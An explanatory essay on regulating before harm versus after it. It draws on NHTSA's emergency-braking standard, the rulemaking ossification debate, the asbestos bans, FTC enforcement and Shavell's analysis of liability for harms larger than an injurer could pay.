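# Regulating before harm or after it: anticipatory rules, case-by-case enforcement, and risks that are catastrophic or irreversible

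## What is the difference between regulating before harm and regulating after it?

Governments control dangerous activities in two broad ways. Anticipatory, or ex ante, regulation imposes duties before harm has occurred, such as safety standards, licences and required tests. Under retrospective, or ex post, regulation, an agency or court acts after a defect, violation or injury has appeared, usually one case at a time. Familiar forms include fines, recalls and lawsuits. Most countries use both, often for the same product. An American drug maker, for example, needs a licence before it sells a new drug and can still be sued if the drug injures someone.

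How much to rely on regulating before harm and how much on regulating after it is an old question in law and economics. The question has returned with advanced AI, where some of the harms people fear would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Much of the American debate, though, starts from car safety. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst restate the finding of their 1990 book on the US car-safety agency: American "legal culture" makes general, forward-looking safety standards hard to adopt and case-by-case recalls easy to carry out.

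### One hazard, four responses

Some crashes happen because a car does not stop for something in front of it. Automatic emergency braking, which detects an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not, is meant to address this hazard. A government has at least four ways to reduce such crashes.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety agency, can write a general standard. Congress ordered one for automatic emergency braking in November 2021, and NHTSA proposed it in June 2023 and adopted it in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) amended the rule slightly after carmakers objected. Every new light vehicle must avoid touching a test car or a pedestrian dummy in track tests that run at up to 62 miles per hour, and carmakers have until September 2029 to comply.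 The agency acts first and must justify the standard by showing that it is practicable, meets the need for safety and is stated in objective terms, but nobody has to show that any particular car has hurt anyone.

A regulator can require pre-market approval. The United States does this for drugs but not for cars. If it did so for braking systems, the maker would have to run the prescribed tests, submit the results and sell nothing until the regulator agreed. Issacharoff (2007), in *Regulating after the Fact*, describes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses new drugs, as the American agency closest to the permit systems common elsewhere. Under pre-market approval, the company has to prove safety, and the product stays off the market until there is enough evidence. Coglianese (2023), in *AI Safety and Accountability*, asks AI researchers whether developers should have to demonstrate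 safety before use, or whether the government should have to show that a tool is unsafe before it can remove it.

NHTSA can order a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners of cars already sold and repair the defect. The agency has to prove that a safety defect exists. Mashaw and Harfst recount that in the 1970s federal courts accepted more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related component as sufficient proof, even if NHTSA could not say what had caused them and no accident had followed. If the sensors in one model kept failing, the agency could use the number of failures as evidence of a defect, and would not have to show what level of braking the whole industry could reach by 2029.

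Or it can leave the matter to a damages suit. The injured person or their family must start the case and persuade a court that the maker was at fault or its product was defective, and that this caused the injury. In April 2019 a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and held it liable for about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The case was still going in July 2026, when three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to throw out the award or at least cut the punitive part, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech).

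### Timing, generality and ambition

Regulating before harm differs from regulating after it only in timing. The timing doesn't determine how general a decision is, meaning whether it binds everyone in a class or resolves a single case. Nor does it determine how ambitious a rule is. A technology-forcing standard requires more safety than the industry now provides or plans to provide, while a modest standard requires only what most firms already do. People who argue about regulation often assume that timing settles these other questions, and examples like the braking rule make the mistake easy because that rule is early, general and ambitious.

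Regulators can act before harm occurs and still decide case by case. The FDA licenses drugs before any patient is hurt, but it licenses one product at a time, based on the evidence for that product. Merger control works similarly but is less strict. Under a 1976 statute that Issacharoff discusses, certain companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission before they merge and then wait. If the agency does not respond in time, they may go ahead.

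A judgment in a damages suit over one accident can change the law for everybody. A Florida appeals court recently upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that the ruling also left standing a presumption of product defect, which matters to manufacturers and claimants with no connection to that car.

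Some instruments are hard to classify by timing. A recall counts as retrospective because it follows the sale and the discovery of a defect, yet a car may be recalled before anyone is injured. New York requires milk dealers to pay into a bond in advance, but the purpose is to make accountability possible afterward, by letting farmers collect on unpaid claims.

Measures with the same timing and generality can still differ in how much they demand, as two on automatic emergency braking do. In 2016 twenty carmakers pledged to fit the technology to at least 95% of their vehicles, in a deal brokered by NHTSA and the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). To count, a system had to cut the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all twenty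 have now met the pledge. The federal standard also applies before harm and covers much the same vehicles, but it requires them to avoid contact entirely at speeds up to 62 mph.

NHTSA acknowledged that its rule was technology-forcing. Carmakers pointed out that only one vehicle in the agency's tests of 2023 models had avoided contact at every speed in every scenario, and even it had failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that the car cost less than the market average and that its maker had not designed it to meet the rule. The industry's trade association still called the requirement "practically impossible with available technology" (Carrier Management, 2025). By November 2026 the agency, under a new administration, had moved closer to that view. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal to push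 the main deadline to 2031, on the ground that the technology had progressed less than expected.

Mashaw and Harfst call a rule technology-forcing if it requires an improvement that manufacturers would not have pursued on their own. The device can be well understood, as long as carmakers did not want to install it. Requiring even a very advanced device does not count if every carmaker is already installing it. In their view, most of NHTSA's later standards required what carmakers were already installing.

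### How American agencies make rules and decide cases

An American agency normally makes general rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. It publishes a proposal with its reasons, takes comments from anyone, and then publishes a final rule with its responses to the main objections. The plan to delay the braking standard is at the comment stage, which lasts 60 days. The other basic method is adjudication, in which the agency applies the law to a particular party on particular facts and issues an order. Examples include a decision on a licence and a finding that a named broker broke the securities laws.

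Courts can review both. The usual test is whether the agency's action was "arbitrary and capricious", a phrase from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and explained its choice rationally. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice, but they can apply the test leniently or strictly, and lawyers call the strict version "hard look" review. An agency may defend itself in court only on the reasons it gave when it acted, so it has a strong incentive to answer every objection in advance. NHTSA's reply to the carmakers, for example, even discusses the robot that presses the brake pedal in tests.

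Many statutes also allow pre-enforcement review, a court challenge to a rule before anyone has applied it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, petitioned a federal appeals court to review NHTSA's braking rule on 17 January 2025, ten days before the rule was due to take effect and more than four years before any car had to comply. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court put the case on hold in February 2025 at the government's request and that it was still on hold in April 2026. A dispute at this stage is necessarily about predictions of what engineers will manage by 2029 and what it will cost, whereas a recall case is about how existing cars have performed.

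Congress often gives an agency both methods and leaves the choice open. The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, had to approve a plan to reorganise a utility holding company. While successive plans were pending, the company's managers bought preferred stock that would have brought them more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. They had committed no fraud, and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them convert the stock on the same terms as other holders. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that order in 1943 because the SEC had based it on court precedents that did not support it. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience and the aims of the statute, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

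In *Chenery*, the Court said that agencies should fill gaps in a statute through general rules as far as possible. But an agency may meet a problem that it could not have foreseen, does not yet understand well enough to fix in a rule, or finds too varied for any rule to capture. It must then be free to decide case by case, and the choice lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". The managers had bought their stock before the SEC announced the standard it applied to them. The Court answered that every case of first impression has some retroactive effect, which judges must weigh against the harm of a result that defeats the statute. *Chenery* also shows that an agency can act beforehand without a general rule. The SEC acted before the reorganisation terms took effect, in a single case, and used that case to announce a new standard of conduct.

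An agency's freedom to choose between rules and orders has limits. Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, note that the Environmental Protection Agency must set pollution standards by rule, while the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission can impose sanctions only by order. They also think that lawyers have read far too much into *Chenery II*, an opinion only four justices signed, and that making new law in the course of taking someone's property raises serious constitutional problems. They admit that current doctrine is against them. Mashaw and Harfst's claim is interesting because, for now, an agency with both powers may generally use either. If such an agency keeps choosing cases, the reason must be something other than a ban on rules.

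### Describing the size of a danger

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (Logue 2016) gives the example of a product with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, an expected loss of $100 per unit sold. Economists speak of risk when the probabilities needed for this calculation are reliable, and of uncertainty when people can name the possible outcomes but cannot put reliable probabilities on them.

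Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive. Harm is catastrophic if it is so large that those responsible could not pay for it and a society would struggle to recover. The extinction of a beetle species is irreversible but may not be catastrophic, while a country may eventually rebuild after a catastrophic financial crisis.

### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

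Compensation is a poor substitute for preventing an injury, and it can't help someone who has died. NHTSA estimated that its braking standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. If that is roughly right, many people would be killed or hurt while waiting for lawsuits to produce the same improvement. The threat of a later penalty also deters only those who expect to pay it, a point Galle (2015) argues most forcefully in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*. In an example that The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating Before Harms Occur* takes from his article, a company with $10 million in assets has little reason to care whether it faces a penalty of $11 million or $100 million, since the effect on it is much the same. Its managers may also have left by the time the penalty is imposed, or its lobbyists may have got it reduced. Some people don't know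 how large the dangers they create are. The owners of a small roadside hotel may have no idea how much harm a fire would do without sprinklers, whereas the local fire authority probably does.

The main argument for waiting until harm has occurred is that decisions can be better informed. A regulator that acts early has to guess how much harm will occur, to whom and when, and if it prescribes a technology, it must also know what the alternatives cost and how well they work. A regulator that acts afterwards can measure the harm. Precautions are left to the company, which usually understands its own product best and knows it may have to pay for any harm it causes. Logue finds this argument most convincing for large, sophisticated firms with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, and even Galle grants that acting afterwards yields useful information when firms differ from one another.

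Regulating after harm also lets new products and businesses enter the market without prior approval. Issacharoff cites a study of 85 countries in which heavier regulation of entry was associated with more corruption and a larger unofficial economy, but not with better goods. He argues that the United States regulates heavily but focuses more on consequences than on entry, and that private claimants do much of the enforcement. Between 2000 and 2002, class actions recovered twice as much for victims of securities fraud as the SEC and the Department of Justice did. He considers open entry defensible only while people who are harmed can get the relevant information and have a court hear their claims, and he wrote the article because he thought American legislators were taking that access away.

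## Do agencies in general find case-by-case enforcement easier than rules?

Mashaw and Harfst studied only one agency, and NHTSA may not be typical. But other scholars make a much broader claim, known as ossification, that court review and procedure have made rulemaking so slow and burdensome that American agencies avoid it. The claim describes everyday rulemaking poorly, since agencies still write thousands of rules a year, most of them fairly quickly. It is more accurate for ambitious rules that an industry is determined to fight, and more accurate still where the agency has to prove its case while the product stays on sale.

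### What makes a rule expensive

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applied the word "ossification" to rulemaking at a Duke Law School conference in 1990. The law professor Thomas McGarity developed the idea into a theory. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), he argued that rulemaking now required so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews that it was no longer clearly superior to case-by-case decisions.

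He mostly blamed the courts. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. Under hard-look review, however, judges may reject a rule because the agency failed to answer one significant comment, so companies hire consultants to supply more such comments. McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, told a Senate subcommittee that even if the court asks only for a better explanation, the staff have by then moved to other work, and the agency may never reissue the rule.

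Cost-benefit review makes rulemaking more expensive and can delay it. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of any rule with an economic effect above $100 million, and of numerous alternatives to it. One analysis can cost more than a million dollars. The rule then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews significant rules, where officials can demand changes or delay it. McGarity thought avoiding OIRA was perhaps the main reason agencies sought alternatives to rulemaking. He also noted that delay suits a president who wants less regulation, because nobody has to defend a decision to do nothing.

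In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) quote rough odds from law professor Richard Pierce. An agency will seldom write a rule if it expects the process to take five to ten years and the rule to have an even chance of surviving in court. At those odds, each surviving rule would take an average of ten to twenty years of proceedings.

If McGarity was right, agencies would have proposed fewer rules from the mid-1970s, taken longer to finish them, abandoned more of them and turned to other tools, such as guidance documents and individual cases. In 1993 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on procedure, wrote that informed observers generally agreed that rulemaking had become less effective and more time-consuming.

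### What the counts show

Social scientists later looked for this effect and mostly did not find it. Anne Joseph O'Connell's 2008 study covered rulemaking across the federal government from 1983 to 2003. *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013) quotes her conclusion that "the administrative state is not significantly ossified". According to Coglianese's review of the research, published on the legal website Jotwell, nine of the ten agencies O'Connell examined closely took less than two years per rule on average. O'Connell did find a rise in binding rules issued without prior comment, as one would expect if agencies were avoiding the procedure.

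Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. They compared how long proposed rules took to become final with and without extra hurdles, such as White House review. The hurdles didn't slow rules down overall and may have sped them up, although this benefit faded, and perhaps reversed, as proposals aged. One possible reason for the speedup is that agencies put more effort into rules that politicians are watching.

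These data begin after ossification had supposedly set in, so they can't show a change. For their 2012 article, the Yackees collected about 2,700 rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990, and compared the years before and after the end of 1975. The department manages public land, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes, and most of its main agencies existed throughout that period. The yearly averages start in 1955 because the department made little use of notice and comment before then.

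| Department of the Interior | Up to 1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rules per year | 72 | 111 |
| Final rules per year | 62 | 94 |
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules completed within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

Only the fall in speed fits the theory, but the department still finished about 90% of its later rules within two years, and only seventeen in the whole set took five years or more. The department spent some of the extra time explaining its rules. A typical park rule in 1959 dealt with the public's comments in one sentence, whereas a 1986 rule on signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, took nearly 6,000 words. Congress caused much of the growth in volume. The Fish and Wildlife Service nearly tripled its output after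 the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs, which Congress largely ignored in the 1980s, cut its output by about a third.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Yackees had tested too broad a claim, though he admitted that supporters of the ossification thesis, himself included, had often stated it that way. He wrote that ossification affects only controversial rules with high stakes, roughly the hundred a year that the White House classes as economically significant. He also objected that the Yackees had started measuring too late, because an agency does much of its work before it publishes a proposal. Wendy Wagner and two colleagues had found that ninety EPA rules took an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce suggested using the deadlines Congress sets to judge whether a rule takes too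 long. EPA had met 17% of its 328 deadlines for rules under the Clean Air Act.

Pierce makes a good point about the clock, but he takes it too far when he applies EPA's ratio to the Interior Department and concludes that most of Interior's rules really took six to eight years. The rules Wagner studied set limits on toxic air pollution, and there is little reason to think a hunting or camping rule needs as much preparation. Missed deadlines may also show only that Congress sets unrealistic ones. And the Yackees' 2010 study had already found that economically significant rules were no more prone to delay than other rules, at least once an agency had proposed them.

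### Why counting cannot settle the matter

An agency that expects to lose in court may never propose a rule. The abandoned rule then appears in no dataset, so the agency's success rate still looks excellent. The Yackees acknowledge that they can't test for this.

Rules also differ in size. Nou and Stiglitz point out in *Regulatory Bundling* that an agency can combine several rules into one or split one into several. Febrizio (2022) suggests that agencies may be issuing fewer rules partly because each has grown larger. Neither the number of rules nor their page count measures how much they demand. Coglianese told the Senate that NHTSA's safety rules took up more than twice as many pages in 2002 as in 1976, but Mashaw and Harfst found that most of the later rules required what carmakers were already installing.

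McGarity told the Yackees over dinner that he had meant that rulemaking works worse than it should, not worse than it once did. They conceded that this claim may be untestable. But they looked for signs that the public had wanted far more regulation after 1975 than it got, and found that public opinion had been moving away from regulation.

McGarity told the Senate in 2013 that the rulemaking process works reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones. He limited his claim of ossification to rules "that really matter" and that companies will spend heavily to defeat. This is plausible, but it comes close to defining ossified rules as the ones that meet resistance. Pierce concedes that nobody has studied enough high-stakes rules to give statistically reliable results, so the claim rests on the histories of individual rules.

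### The asbestos ban

EPA began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and adopted it in 1989. Asbestos, a mineral fibre once common in insulation, pipes and brakes, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The rule would have taken almost all asbestos products off the market in stages. EPA expected it to prevent at least 148 deaths at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

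In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. Their main objection was that EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing but hadn't worked out the costs and benefits of the options in between, even though the Toxic Substances Control Act told it to choose the least burdensome measure that would protect people adequately. The judges also found parts of the ban far too expensive, and remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

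The Act required "substantial evidence", a stricter test than most rules face, so the case isn't typical. But EPA reacted as McGarity would have predicted, and did not use that provision to ban another chemical already on the market for the next quarter of a century. It also had no equivalent of a recall to use instead, and an agency can shift from rules to cases only if its statute authorizes it to bring them. Lawsuits by injured workers, which the same court had made possible in 1973, did much to drive asbestos out of American products.

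Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. Chemical makers challenged the ban as too strict, and a union and public-health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, held for the court that none of the challengers had shown standing, the concrete injury a party needs to sue. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, and that the asbestos already in buildings remains unregulated.

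The court never examined EPA's reasons, so nobody knows whether they would have survived review. Another case suggests caution. In September 2026 the same court unanimously threw out EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, even though Congress had rewritten the statute to make such rules easier. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses and that the judges rejected both the legal reasoning and the evidence behind it.

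### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, relies heavily on case-by-case enforcement. Its statute forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices and doesn't mention data security or AI. In 1975 Congress made general rules under that provision unusually laborious to write, requiring hearings at which opponents may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. McGarity told the Senate that the FTC rarely writes rules unless Congress specifically orders it to, and makes policy in individual enforcement actions instead.

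From the early 2000s the FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that had failed to protect their customers' data, and almost all of them settled. A typical settlement lasted twenty years and required a written security programme, with an outside assessment every two years. Lawyers for other companies studied these settlements to work out what the FTC expected, so agreements with individual companies came to serve as a rough code for whole industries.

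The FTC has treated AI similarly. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. In December 2023 it reached a settlement barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The FTC brought both cases without a rule on facial recognition, and it did not have to work out what every shop in the country could achieve.

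Companies objected that they had no fair notice of what the law required. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told hotels how much security was enough. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2015. The judges held that Wyndham was entitled to know that the statute might apply to it, but not to a detailed standard in advance, and that it could hardly claim surprise after the second break-in.

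LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court. A file with details of about 9,300 patients had become available on a file-sharing network, and the FTC ordered the company to adopt a reasonable security programme. In 2018 another appeals court threw out the order because it did not require LabMD to do or stop doing anything specific. The FTC wrote more specific orders after that. But the ruling came five years after the FTC's complaint, when the laboratory had already been closed for years. The Yackees point out that contested cases, with their hearings and testimony, can be slower than rulemaking. The FTC's method takes few resources mainly because most companies settle.

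The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the provision, and in 2021 the Supreme Court closed the route the agency had mostly used to win refunds for consumers. McGarity wants agencies to do more, but he shares some of the companies' complaint. He says that when an agency makes policy through cases, firms don't know the standard in advance, and neither they nor the people the policy is meant to protect get a chance to comment.

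The FTC has tried both methods on subscriptions and had more success with case-by-case enforcement. In October 2024 it adopted a rule that would have made cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. An appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a preliminary cost-benefit analysis. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC case about much the same conduct, namely how it had signed people up for its Prime service and made it hard to leave. That case relied partly on a 2010 statute about online subscriptions, not only on broadly worded law. The FTC can write rules when few companies object. It completed one against fake customer reviews in 2024, less than two years after first announcing the idea.

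### When silence blocks the product

While EPA was defending its asbestos ban and the FTC its subscription rule, companies could carry on as before. They gained from every month of delay, and the agency had to prove its case. Under pre-market approval, the company must prove its case and can't sell the product until the regulator acts. It therefore has good reason to supply data and little reason to start a lawsuit that would prolong the wait. *Informal Rulemaking* (Bain, 1978) observed that licensing delays had made nuclear plants less attractive to build. The regulator would save little work by waiting for harm and then bringing a case, because the applicant already does most of the work for approval.

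The same agency can behave very differently when it writes rules than when it decides individual cases. The FDA took from 1959 to 1970 to settle how much peanut a product must contain to be called peanut butter. The FDA wanted 90%, the two leading brands had 87%, and the hearing transcript ran to nearly 8,000 pages. The Yackees cite a study that attributes part of the delay to the FDA's lack of interest. In those same years the FDA was deciding on new drugs one application at a time, and nobody could sell a drug while its maker was arguing with the agency.

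In another example, McGarity mentions that EPA issues hundreds of pesticide tolerances (legal limits on residues in food) every year without trouble. He attributes this to the low stakes. But farmers can't legally sell a crop with residues of a pesticide that has no tolerance or exemption, so manufacturers and growers want EPA to act. That would explain the lack of resistance at least as well.

Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than whether regulation comes before or after harm. A licence and an industry-wide safety standard both come before harm, yet agencies struggle mainly with the standard. NHTSA also bears the burden of proof in recalls, but the courts made that burden light by accepting a record of failures without a known cause. Agencies seem drawn to cases because they have to prove so little, and they usually have to prove less once harm has occurred.

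The comparison is imperfect because a licence covers one product and a standard covers an industry, so the scope of the decision changes along with the burden. A regulator can also avoid the problem in other ways. Pierce describes the federal steamboat board of 1852, which could set rules for boilers and license the people who ran them. Congress required little of the board beyond giving reasons for its actions, and no court could review those actions. Within five years, boiler explosions had fallen by 80%. Pierce credits the absence of court-enforced procedure, although the board's licensing power may also have helped.

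### American rulemaking since 2024

Until 2024, a rule gave an agency a large advantage in court. Under the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, most readily when the reading was in a rule that had been through notice and comment. In 2010 the Yackees asked eleven Interior Department regulators whether guidance and other informal statements could replace rules. All eleven said no, largely because courts deferred to rules and not to guidance.

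The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, so a rule takes as much work to make as before but gives the agency less protection in court. Agencies can still win these cases. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA Forever Chemicals Rules* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's decision to list the two most common "forever chemicals" as hazardous substances, rejecting the argument that EPA had no legal basis to do so. Enforcement also became harder in June 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the SEC can't impose fines for fraud in its own hearings and must go before a jury.

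The White House has made new rules much less attractive. An executive order of January 2025 tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one. POGO's *Trump Administration Deregulatory Push Risks Corporate Capture* calls any such quota arbitrary. Quotas also encourage agencies to bundle rules together, which will make future rule counts even less informative. Another order, in February 2025, extended White House review to independent agencies such as the FTC.

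The administration wants to make rules easier to repeal. *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes a memo in which the acting head of OIRA complained of "ossification" and offered faster review and lighter analysis for actions that reduce regulation. A former head of OIRA objected in *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) that the memo puts speed ahead of durability.

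Her worry has some support. *The deregulation machine hits bureaucratic resistance*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that favours deregulation, reports that new rulemaking froze in 2025 but sweeping repeals had not happened. The largest rollbacks had come from sixteen congressional resolutions. EPA tried a shortcut by asking a court to invalidate its own 2024 limit on soot, but the judges unanimously refused in June 2026 (Daly 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*).

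Agencies can drop policy made through cases more easily than policy made through rules. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a year-old order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, saying the order burdened innovation. The reversal required only a vote of the commissioners. To remove the soot limit, EPA would normally have to propose a new rule, answer the comments and defend the result in court.

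## When can liability for harm replace a rule made in advance?

If agencies struggle to adopt ambitious safety rules, it matters how well lawsuits can prevent harm instead. A company that expects to pay for every injury it causes has a reason to prevent injuries even if no agency tells it to. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed when that reason is strong enough and found, roughly, that liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for harms larger than the injurer could pay for.

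### Shavell's four determinants

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the person or firm creating the danger, which is an advantage when they know more about it than an agency does. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their back yard. No agency could know how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage. But knowledge is not a reason to prefer liability when everybody knows the relevant facts, such as the danger of driving fast past a school, or when an agency knows more than the firm, as it may if judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise.

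Regulation has an advantage over liability whenever the harm could exceed the injurer's assets. A hotel fire or a dam collapse can easily do more damage than the owner could pay for. The owner then faces liability for only part of the harm, whereas an agency can order any company, rich or poor, to install sprinklers.

The case for regulation is also stronger when those who cause harm might escape a lawsuit. A patient with lung cancer may never learn whether the cause was the workplace, medical X-rays or something else. Some harms appear only after many years, and others are spread across so many people that no single victim would find it worthwhile to sue. A large enough disaster might leave the courts unable to function.

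Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because courts do nothing until someone has been hurt, while an agency has to check on firms that may never hurt anybody. If careful behaviour prevented every accident, liability would cost nothing to run. But it is expensive once accidents happen. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

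Shavell thought existing law broadly followed this pattern, since it leaves back-yard accidents to the courts and regulates major hazards to health and the environment, but only approximately, because interest groups also influence the law. His comparison assumes that an agency can adopt the standard it considers best. He mentioned asbestos as a danger for which liability may give too little incentive to take care, yet lawsuits achieved more against it than EPA's 1989 ban. Liability can work better than a rule simply because the rule never takes effect, although workers had to fall ill from asbestos before they could sue.

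### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company's business has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, so its benefit to society would be well above its cost. But the company has only $20 billion in assets and can't lose more than that, so its own expected liability would fall only from $200 million to $100 million. If it cares only about money, it will not spend $1 billion to save $100 million. It would take the precaution only if it had at least about $200 billion to lose, because only then would its expected liability fall by $1 billion.

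Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it has caused. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Such people take too little care, or none if their assets are small enough. They also engage in dangerous activities too often. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose no more than $100 million.

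The trillion-dollar company has the same problem. Even with the precaution, its business carries an expected harm of $5 billion, so society should want it to operate only if the benefits exceed $6 billion. But if the company skips the precaution, its expected liability is $0.2 billion, and it will operate for any profit above that. Raising the award after the disaster, for instance with punitive damages, makes no difference to a company that would already lose everything.

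These figures assume strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the company were sure a court would accept the precaution as sufficient, buying it would remove the whole 1% chance of losing its assets, so the company would buy it once those assets reached $100 billion. Shavell therefore considers the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence. But a careful company would pay nothing towards the remaining $5 billion of expected harm, so a negligence rule does less to discourage businesses that are too dangerous to run at all.

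A low chance of being sued raises the threshold. If the company would be held liable only half the time, it would need $400 billion under strict liability before the precaution paid for itself. Courts can compensate by doubling the damages in successful cases, but only if the company can pay the larger sum.

The size of the disaster doesn't affect the threshold. If the harm were $10 trillion, the precaution would be worth $50 billion to society and still only $0.1 billion to the company. The gap may be smaller in practice, because managers also care about prison, their reputations and their own safety, and because a precaution against a disaster may also prevent smaller accidents that the company would have to pay for. Anyone who wants to rely on liability for a trillion-dollar harm has to show that these incentives are strong enough to make companies take such precautions.

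### A regulator that cannot tell companies apart

An agency could order the company to take the precaution. But suppose only some of ten similar companies pose the risk, and the agency can't tell which. A rule for all ten costs $10 billion, and society gains $5 billion for each dangerous company. Overall, the rule loses $5 billion if one company is dangerous, breaks even if two are, and gains $5 billion if three are.

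Liability would do much better if the companies knew which of them were dangerous and could pay for the harm in full. If two were dangerous, only those two would buy the precaution, so society would spend $2 billion to avoid $10 billion in expected losses. The uniform rule avoids the same losses but spends another $8 billion on precautions at harmless companies. Shavell attributes this advantage to liability when private parties have better information than the regulator. But if each company had only $20 billion, none of the ten would act, and the rule would be better than liability if at least three were dangerous.

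The agency's ignorance matters less as the harm grows. If each disaster would cost $10 trillion, the rule would be worth having even if only one company in fifty were dangerous. Greater harm doesn't make liability more effective in the same way, because the amount the company could lose stays fixed. But the agency still has to estimate how likely the disaster is and how much the precaution helps. Without these estimates, it can't say what share of companies would have to be dangerous to justify the rule.

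A regulator may learn more after companies start operating, but stopping them may then be costly. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) analyse when such a regulator should commit not to reconsider an approval.

### Why the formal model favours using both

In Shavell's formal model, parties differ in the amount of harm, *h*, they would cause in an accident. Each spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident. Society does best when each party minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. This means spending on care until the last dollar reduces expected harm by one dollar.

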